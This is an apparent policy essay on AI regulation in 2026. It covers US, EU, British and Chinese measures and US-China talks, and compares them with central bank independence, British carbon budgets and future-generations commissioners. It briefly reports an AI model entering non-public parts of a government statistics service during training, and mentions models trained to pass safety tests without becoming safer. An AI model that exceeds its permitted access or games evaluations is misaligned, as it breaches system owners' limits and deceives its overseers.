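The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment rather than a fine. Ignoring the accord might also hasten tougher rules, because it mentions future "laws or regulations".

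The accord followed a run of safety failures at AI companies. Earlier in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both said they were slowing development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Altman wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

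Two leading companies were therefore willing to hold back somewhat, which gave the government an unusually good chance to impose a common rule. If Gan's model is right, such a rule would have reduced the danger much more than one company slowing down alone. However, the accord leaves each company to police itself.

The approaching election may help explain this choice, since the accord was highly visible and cost the government almost nothing. But safety failures had been in the news all month and Trump had met Xi Jinping the week before, which could also explain the timing. If the accord was mainly an election gesture, officials will probably lose interest now that the election is over; otherwise, outside evaluators should be at work in 2027.

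Lobbying also explains the accord less fully than it explains the June order, because the companies did not all want the same thing. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that they were accepting responsibility, while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start".

### Would a lead over China make AI safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In his view, it rests on three false promises:

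1. A lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards would soon disappear.
2. Faster innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a review which found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small.
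3. Greater security. Without checks, dangerous capabilities spread to hostile governments and terrorists, and companies rush to deploy systems they can't control.

The figures for the first point may understate America's lead. Two models can score similarly on a test that is easy for both and still differ a great deal on harder work. The second point is weaker, because an emissions limit usually lets a factory keep running, whereas a safety test can hold up a release altogether.

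Bessent made the opposing case in November, saying that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A sound argument supports this. If American defenders get a powerful hacking model six months before hostile users have one as good, they can use that time to find and repair flaws. A lead can also encourage caution. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is well ahead may prefer to pause even if its rival races.

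The leader has to use up some of its lead to get either benefit. The June order, for example, encourages companies to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models, so that they can fix their software before attackers can use the models against it. Ninety days of early access instead of 30 would have given operators more time to make these fixes, so a president who valued the lead as a source of safety had a reason to prefer the longer period.

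The case for dropping a safeguard depends on the size of a country's lead. If a safeguard delays a country by three months, one that is nine months ahead could keep it and still lead by six. A country only two months ahead would lose its lead, but that would be a small loss if its rival was about to catch up anyway. Dropping the safeguard makes most sense if even a brief lead could settle the race for good. The decision then depends on the chance of a catastrophe, as in the models of the race.

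Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories, but that can't be the whole explanation. The same week as the Shenzhen summit, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Such restrictions probably cost American chip makers sales, so the government was willing to hurt a powerful industry to stay ahead. People who want stricter rules also feel the pressure of the race. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, calls for stronger regulation but thinks competition with China makes it harder to slow down, according to GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026).

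### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the American orders, allows regulators to fine companies. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and its duties for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

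Companies do not have to comply with these duties until the new dates. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI, began to apply in August 2025.

The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a reasonable ground for some delay. Chatham House attributes Europe's wider retreat from regulation to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. It adds that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, had already weakened the Act's requirements for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built.

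Elections are a poor explanation for the postponement. The next European Parliament election is due in June 2029, so both new dates fall within the current Parliament's term. Members who wanted to avoid blame for the costs would have chosen a later date. (National governments, which also had a say, face elections at different times.)

Europe's rivalry with the United States and China also differs from the rivalry between those two countries. The EU has few frontier AI companies, so its governments worry less about who builds superintelligence first than about European businesses falling behind. Late standards and industry pressure together explain the delay better than either alone. If late standards had been the only problem, the EU could have kept the duties that companies could meet without the standards.

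The postponement may make the next deadline harder to keep. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money that less careful competitors saved. A company that expects another postponement now has less reason to prepare. If many companies are therefore unprepared in December 2027, the EU will have a good argument for postponing the duties again. This is the same time inconsistency as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

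The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to create fake nude images of people. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had begun in December. Legislators acted quickly against a harm with identifiable victims and postponed protection against less visible harms. That looks like short-termism, but a ban on one kind of app is also much easier to write and follow than rules for a whole class of AI systems.

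### Britain waits for other countries

The Labour Party won the 2024 British election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, Britain still had no such law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September.

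On 30 November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal, and Britain will seek support for it in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

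Electoral pressure can't explain much of this delay. Labour won a large majority and did not have to call another election until 2029, so it had several years to pass even an unpopular law. Chatham House points instead to the government's efforts to attract American investment and bring Britain's business environment closer to that of the United States. Britain competes with other countries for data centres and research offices, and it might lose some of them if it regulated alone. It faces this pressure even though it is not racing the United States to superintelligence.

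Waiting makes sense if Britain would regulate as soon as others did, as in a stag hunt. But the G20 works by consensus, so waiting for it gives its most powerful member, the United States, something close to a veto over British law. Eleven days before Burnham's speech, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

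Parliament could avoid this by passing a law that takes effect only once a certain number of other countries have adopted similar rules. If the government refused even that, fear of acting alone would no longer convincingly explain the delay.

### China without competitive elections

China's leaders face no competitive elections, yet the country regulates AI more strictly than the United States in some ways. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output within political limits set by the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

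China's rules are binding, whereas the American June order is voluntary. That weakens the argument that any rules would put American companies at a disadvantage because their Chinese competitors have none. But the Chinese rules mainly protect the state's control over information. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model and using it internally. The American order has a similar gap, because its 30-day period is tied to a public release.

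Xi has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the same event. It also cites Chinese commentators who expect further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion, compared with reported private investment of $110 billion in the United States.

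Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and has no term limit as president, yet his government shows little sign of being readier than others to accept costly safeguards on AI. It should be readier if elections were the main reason governments neglect the dangers of AI. His government supports human control in principle while encouraging Chinese companies to build more capable systems as fast as they can, much as the American government does with its own companies.

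China is only one country, though, and it may be hurrying because it is behind, like the weaker country in Roussel and colleagues' model. It might behave differently if it were two years ahead. The comparison therefore makes elections look less important, but it can't show that they have no effect.

### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after a summit between Biden and Xi the previous November, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). More than two years then passed without another official round, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

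Biden stayed in office for eight months after the Geneva meeting without holding a second one, so the change of president can't be the only cause of the gap. Trump's return may well have made the gap longer, though, which would give the linking claim some support.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would draw up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models from groups outside government control, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, the presidents established a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay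 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel requires very little of either government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly said who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. In June, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training exercise. If it had entered a Chinese government system, nothing either side has published would show whether Washington had to tell Beijing.

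A warning could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which would benefit both. But it would also reveal a weakness and perhaps the model's capabilities. There is no known penalty for staying silent, so each government will probably use the channel only when it expects to gain.

The channel is still useful, partly because it doesn't require either country to slow down. Both governments would want to avoid a war over a misunderstanding even if each were certain the other would keep racing. The channel's creation is therefore weak evidence about whether they could agree to hold back.

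The two governments had promised another exchange in November. Bessent expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention the subject. By 17 November neither government had announced a date for a separate meeting. The presidents met in Shenzhen two days later, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. It isn't clear whether this was the promised exchange or whether officials also met separately. Neither government announced an agreement on testing.

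Some Chinese scholars expected only limited cooperation. AI Safety China quotes one at Tsinghua University who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on evaluating model safety and joint exercises on AI risks. These would at least give officials practice in working together before a crisis.

### The Shenzhen statement on military AI

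Bessent was the only source for the news from Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this in a television interview on 20 November, and added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reports.

A drone that chose its own target would violate the first of these two versions but might not violate the second, because one drone strike is hardly a major military action. Neither government has published an agreed text, so nobody outside the meeting can tell which version the presidents accepted.

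China's official account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the article doesn't mention a military pledge. The two governments had also described the September summit differently. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's statement called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Bessent may have described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, but China can easily disown an understanding that only the United States has announced.

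Biden and Xi set a precedent for a firmer commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower, but both governments stated it publicly, so each could at least cite the other's statement.

The new pledge would be very difficult to verify. An inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether an officer weighed an AI system's advice or simply approved it. The pledge may hold anyway if neither president wants a machine to start a war without permission. Bessent said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". If he was right, it is a sensible precaution but not an example of rivals giving up an advantage.

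### Declarations without the leading powers

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and doesn't define when testing is appropriate, so a company could sign it and carry on as before.

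The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. They can do as they like, as can the players left out of partial voting in the intergenerational goods game. Because the United States and China lead the AI race, even strict terms would have left much of the danger untouched. A declaration with more signatories might have been even weaker. But the signatures of leading American companies could matter more than those of the six governments, because the companies control models that most of those governments couldn't inspect on their own.

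Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres cannot make countries negotiate or comply. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. Chatham House warns that the UN's need for consensus tends to reduce agreements to whatever the least willing member will accept.

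China officially favours governing AI through the UN. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel, and that talks with the United States could continue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position while Trump opposes global rules, because it can support a UN framework without expecting to have to obey one. If Washington agreed to negotiate, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to let outside inspectors examine China's models.

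## Independent agencies and binding targets

Most of the AI promises governments made in 2026 will last only as long as the politicians in office want to keep them. Other policies have lasted longer because a government gave the decision to officials it could not easily dismiss, or because legislators wrote a target for later governments into law. Central banks have the best record. Britain's climate targets have lasted 18 years but no longer have the Conservative Party's support. Most American regulators probably lost their legal protection against dismissal by the president in June 2026.

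### A banker who dislikes inflation more than voters do

A government that sets interest rates is tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Even when no election is near, it has a reason to break a promise of low inflation, a problem known as time inconsistency. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People then expect lower inflation because they know the banker is less willing to let prices rise to increase employment.

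The banker should still care about jobs, though. In a simplified version of the model, each point of unexpected inflation reduces unemployment by one point, and the public would like unemployment to be k points below its sustainable rate. A shock raises unemployment by s points unless the bank responds. If b is the weight the banker gives to unemployment relative to inflation, then

average inflation = bk

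rise in unemployment after the shock = s/(1 + b)

A lower b reduces inflation but leaves workers more exposed to a shock. The table assumes that k is 2, shocks of 4 points up or down are equally likely, and the public's own b is 1. The public's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between actual and desired unemployment, averaged over good and bad shocks.

| Banker's weight on unemployment | Average inflation | Rise in unemployment after a bad shock | Public's loss |
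|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 2% | 2 points | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.7 points | 13.9 |
| 0 | 0% | 4 points | 20 |

The public does better with a central banker who is moderately strict about inflation than with one who shares its views, and it does worst with one who ignores unemployment.

A central bank is not independent if the government can dismiss the banker before an election. The law therefore gives each of the seven governors of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) a 14-year term, and the president can dismiss a governor only "for cause". The terms are staggered so that one expires every two years, and a president can expect to fill two seats in four years if nobody leaves early.

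### Did independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 per cent inflation a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so it seemed to reduce inflation without making either worse.

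But countries with strong opposition to inflation may choose independent central banks and also keep inflation low in other ways. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Posen argued that a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation explained both central bank independence and low inflation. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Campillo and Miron found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they allowed for other factors, such as openness to trade.

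Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) studied countries that changed their central bank laws in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* They found that making central banks independent reduced inflation most where rulers faced moderate checks. Countries with strong checks already had fairly sensible policies, and rulers who faced weak checks could ignore the new law. Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* and found that journals had favoured striking results, but that independence still had a real effect on inflation after they allowed for this.

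In May 1997, days after winning an election, Britain's Labour government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (Spiegel 1998) compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones and found that investors expected lower inflation after the announcement. Britain's banks and its voters' dislike of inflation had not changed that week, so the Bank's new independence is the most likely reason.

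Before the 1972 election, Richard Nixon successfully pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) uses that episode and records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials to estimate the effect of such pressure. It raised prices strongly and persistently without making the economy grow faster.

Independence therefore probably does reduce inflation, but by less than the 1993 comparison suggests, and only where politicians obey the law that protects it.

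### The pressure on the Federal Reserve

President Trump has tested that protection. On 25 August 2025 he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor appointed by President Biden, over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had previously tried to remove a governor in the Fed's 113-year history (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). The Justice Department also tried to investigate then-chair Jerome Powell over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the case was later dropped (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

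Cook sued and stayed in office. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could remain while the case continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a hearing. It also upheld the law protecting governors but did not define "cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority thought the government's definition was too lenient and Cook's was too strict. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that a president who establishes cause more carefully could still dismiss a governor.

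The Fed kept making decisions that Trump disliked. In June its rate-setting committee voted 12–0 against the cut he wanted, according to *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady* (Kuttner, 2026). Trump had appointed the chair, Kevin Warsh, only that year. In July Trump said that he still wanted a cut but would defer to Warsh, according to *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike* (Halaschak, 2026). In September the Fed raised rates, seven weeks before the midterm elections.

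A rate rise is a policy investment because it makes borrowing more expensive immediately and reduces inflation later. This one came at almost the worst possible time for the governing party, which is good evidence that the Fed's design still works, and better evidence than any single governor staying in office.

In October Trump set up a committee to consider whether there was cause to dismiss Cook, this time with a hearing. All three members work for his administration. In November Cook refused to attend, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

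Cook has only one of the 12 votes on interest rates, but her term runs until 2038. If a president could remove her by searching her old paperwork for mistakes and then holding a hearing, other governors would have a reason to vote as he wished. The protection against removal would still slow him down, which matters when an election is a few months away.

### The president and the regulators

Most other independent agencies fared worse. On the day it ruled on Cook, the Supreme Court also decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The law that created the FTC let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme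 Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains.

In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor*. But in March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause, according to the ABA Journal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities that the Court treats as executive: issuing rules for private parties, judging cases inside the agency and suing in federal court. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the president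 can now probably dismiss the heads of dozens of similar agencies at will.

The Court made an exception for the Fed because it resembles the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses created with some independence from politicians. The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

The old protection against removal had never stopped presidents from gaining control of the FTC. Because commissioners serve seven-year terms, a president could expect to fill about three of the five seats in four years (5 × 4/7 ≈ 2.9), which is a majority. The protection mainly let commissioners disagree with the president without losing their jobs. Its effect is harder to judge than that of central bank independence, because the FTC's work has no single measure like inflation.

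The ruling limits what Congress could do about AI. If it created a commission that licensed frontier models or fined companies, the president could probably dismiss a commissioner who blocked a popular model just before an election. Members of a body that only tested models and reported to Congress might be safer from dismissal. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. But such a body could not stop a company from releasing a model.

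Congress still has other ways to restrain a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of an agency's members to be present before the agency acts, or require more than a simple majority to approve a decision. These rules could backfire, since a president could dismiss members and leave their seats empty until the agency could not act.

If companies may release a model unless the agency objects, a paralysed agency cannot stop them. If they need its approval first, paralysis blocks every release, which gives the president a strong reason to fill the vacant seats. Senators could also refuse to confirm unsuitable replacements. A licensing law could therefore survive a hostile president better than a law that only allowed the agency to intervene, although Congress might repeal it if the delays became too expensive.

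### Britain's carbon budgets

The UK Climate Change Act 2008 leaves decisions with elected politicians but commits them to targets far beyond the next election. It originally required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80 per cent from their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 a Conservative government raised this to net zero, meaning that Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Five-year limits called carbon budgets set the pace:

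1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a limit about 12 years before the period starts.
2. The government proposes a budget, which can be higher or lower than the committee recommended.
3. Both Houses of Parliament must approve it, as ECIU's *Analysis*, from a British think tank on energy and climate, explains.
4. The government must publish plans for staying within the budget, and the committee reports on progress every year.

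Campaigners can sue if the government's plans are inadequate. The High Court ruled against the plans in 2022 and 2024, so ministers had to produce better ones. But the courts can't make a later government build wind farms, and ministers aren't fined for missing a carbon budget.

Britain has met all three budgets completed so far. The figures come from the government's final accounts and are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

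| Budget | Limit | Counted emissions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

Much of Britain's success in meeting its first three carbon budgets came from luck or accounting. The recession after the 2008 financial crisis helped it meet the first. It met the second by a large margin, mainly because of the recession's lasting effects and changes in how it counted emissions covered by the European Union's carbon market. Slower growth than forecasters had expected, and then the pandemic, helped it meet the third. The Climate Change Committee advised governments not to use the surpluses from the second and third budgets to loosen later ones, because most of the surpluses did not result from climate policy.

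Britain's emissions fell to about half their 1990 level by the early 2020s. Coal provided about 40 per cent of the country's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in 2024. But while Britain belonged to the European carbon market, its carbon budgets counted the permits allocated to its power stations instead of what they emitted. Closing a coal plant therefore helped the climate but did not directly help Britain meet its budget.

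The Act may have helped indirectly by convincing companies that climate policy would continue. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The Impact of Strategic Climate Legislation*, interviewed people involved in British climate policy, who credited the Act with improving that policy, especially for electricity. Some of them had worked on the Act or for bodies it created, so they were not neutral.

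### The end of a consensus

The House of Commons passed the original Climate Change Bill by 463 votes to 3. In 2021, under a Conservative government, the sixth carbon budget did not receive a full debate in the Commons, according to ECIU. That consensus has since ended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority (Ward 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*).

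In June 2026 the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed a seventh carbon budget of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. The Commons approved it by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026). TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that all 85 Conservatives and all 6 Reform UK members who voted opposed it. Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish and Welsh nationalists supported it.

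The House of Lords had passed a motion of regret by a single vote the day before, without blocking the budget. In the motion, peers blamed the budget for higher energy prices, lower growth and a need to eat less meat and dairy, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

The targets also became harder, which may partly explain the change. Early cuts came largely from power stations, and most households could ignore them. The seventh budget allows an average of 107 million tonnes a year, compared with about 600 million under the first, so many more people would have to change how they heat their homes and travel. Rising energy prices and competition from Reform UK probably mattered too.

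Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025) records Andrew Bowie, a Conservative energy spokesman, confirming that he wanted to scrap the Act. An opponent had just read out praise for it from Bowie's website. Bowie proposed a repeal bill in September 2026, but it is unlikely to pass while Labour has a majority. A future Parliament could repeal the Act, like almost any other British law, by a simple majority in each House.

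Long deadlines also make targets easy to promise. At least two general elections are due before the seventh budget begins in 2038, so few of the politicians who approved it will have to meet it. The earlier budgets and yearly reports reduce this problem by showing whether a government is falling behind while it is still in office.

### What delegation needs

These cases suggest four conditions under which a government can usefully hand over a decision or bind its successors. Three cases are too few to show that all four are necessary, and the entries in the table are rough judgments.

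| Condition | Central banks | UK climate targets | FTC | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Yes | Yes | Only in part | Only for narrow tasks |
| Broad agreement on the goal | Mostly | No longer | Limited | On more regulation, but not on its aims |
| Available expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mostly inside companies |
| High cost of reversal | Yes | Moderate | Low | Low |

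The first condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Monthly statistics show whether a central bank is keeping inflation down, but no comparable statistic shows whether a regulator is preventing an AI catastrophe. If the regulator's rules cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from 82 to 90 per cent, so voters would learn almost nothing from a decade without a disaster about whether the rules worked.

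A regulator could measure something else, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous task. Companies might then train models to pass the test without making them safer. Carbon budgets had a similar weakness, even though emissions are much easier to count.

Most American voters in both parties think the government does too little to regulate AI, but they don't agree on what regulation should achieve. If Posen is right about inflation, a goal also needs support from powerful groups that want it for their own reasons. Banks, hospitals and insurers could provide that support for protecting software from AI hacking, because they would pay for the damage. It is harder to name an industry that would lobby as strongly to reduce a small chance of human extinction.

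Expertise is less of an obstacle, since a government could hire specialists as the Climate Change Committee did. The committee can get emissions data without a power company's permission, but an AI agency would need a legal right to examine models, including unreleased ones that companies use internally. Without that right, it would know only what the companies chose to show it.

AI policy differs most from monetary policy in how soon reversing a commitment hurts the government. If investors thought a president had taken control of the Fed, they would probably demand higher interest on government debt within hours. Cancelling an AI safety test might first lead to an earlier product launch and a rise in the company's share price. The harm would come only if something went wrong, perhaps under another president. A government could create a more immediate penalty for dropping a safeguard by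 making the safeguard part of a treaty whose other members would respond to a breach.

Long-term targets also suit slow technologies. A power station lasts for decades, so a company can plan around a carbon budget set 12 years ahead. AI rules go out of date much faster, so legislators could instead set the procedure in law, such as independent testing before release, and let experts update the tests. Rogoff's argument for moderation would apply to those experts too. A regulator somewhat more cautious than the public could resist pressure to drop a safeguard, but an extremely cautious one might hold back a model that hospitals needed to defend themselves against hackers.

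Testing models for hacking ability comes closer to meeting these conditions than a general duty to keep AI safe. Testers can count the flaws a model exploits in a fixed set of programs. Governments and banks already want the results, and security agencies employ people who understand them. In the United States, though, the current testing scheme is voluntary and rests on Trump's June order, which the next president could cancel unilaterally.

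## Commissioners, committees and citizens' assemblies for the future

Some countries have tried to make politicians think further ahead without taking decisions away from them. They have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, set up parliamentary committees on the future, or asked randomly chosen citizens for advice. The advice has changed some decisions, though seldom where a lot of money was at stake. Israel and Hungary went further and let a commissioner delay decisions or challenge them in court, but neither country appointed a second commissioner with those powers.

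### Israel's power to delay

In March 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations. The commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, could give an opinion on any bill that might seriously affect future generations in any of 12 fields, including technology, health and natural resources. The Knesset Commission for Future Generations' description of itself, which appeared online in 2016, sets out his main powers:

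- Knesset officials had to send him every bill.
- Committees had to invite him to discuss any bill he considered important, and give him reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion.
- A summary of his opinion went to the whole Knesset with the bill.
- Ministries, local councils and other public bodies had to give him the information he asked for, unless a minister objected on grounds such as national security.

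Shoham had no vote and no formal veto, but his right to reasonable time to study a bill was almost as strong. Krajnyák (2023) calls it an informal veto in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, and reports that Shoham claimed this right even when the law required the Knesset to decide by a certain date. If a committee had 30 days to deal with a bill and he wanted 40 to study it, the committee could ignore him, miss its deadline or change the bill to satisfy him.

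The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes Shoham as writing that a commissioner who caused delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He therefore rarely used his power to delay, and then only behind the scenes, which makes his influence hard to trace. He sat on the steering committee for a mandatory pension law, a policy investment, but that doesn't show what he changed.

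Shoham's term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the commission the next year. Knesset members complained about its cost and about how much it could interfere in their work. One objected that it had gone beyond providing facts and was "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Either complaint might have been enough by itself, so a weaker commission could also have been abolished. But the Knesset controlled the commission's budget and legal existence, so the politicians Shoham delayed had the power to abolish his commission.

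### Hungary's green ombudsman

Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in December 2007 to create a Commissioner for Future Generations, partly for electoral reasons. A leaked speech about how the prime minister had withheld budget information before an election had caused political turmoil, and the parties wanted to show voters that they could still cooperate. This account comes from *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (2010) by Tóth Ambrusné, who worked in the commissioner's office.

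The first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, took office in May 2008 with a six-year term, two years longer than parliament's. He had 35 staff, 19 of them lawyers, and a budget of 267 million forints in 2009, a little under €1 million at the time. He could enter any premises and see any documents during an investigation. He could also tell a company to stop damaging the environment and take it to court if it refused. He could challenge laws in the Constitutional Court and seek to suspend official decisions.

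The office received 422 complaints by the end of 2009. It completed 97 investigations and found that someone had acted improperly in 26 cases. Most of the successes that Tóth Ambrusné described came from the office's advice. A district of Budapest dropped a plan for denser housing beside a busy motorway. Members of parliament proposed changes to a forestry bill that were identical to Fülöp's comments on it. The state also kept paying for its agricultural gene banks, which preserve the genetic diversity of crops, after he warned of the risks of privatising them.

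He had less success when more money was involved. The village of Páty rejected his objections to a golf course, a hotel and up to 1,600 homes. A court sided with the authority that had approved a power plant near a protected wine region. He criticised the 2010 state budget in a public statement, in a letter to the prime minister and at a conference, all without effect. Developers with large investments at stake usually began by disputing his right to investigate, and AI companies would have at least as much reason to do so.

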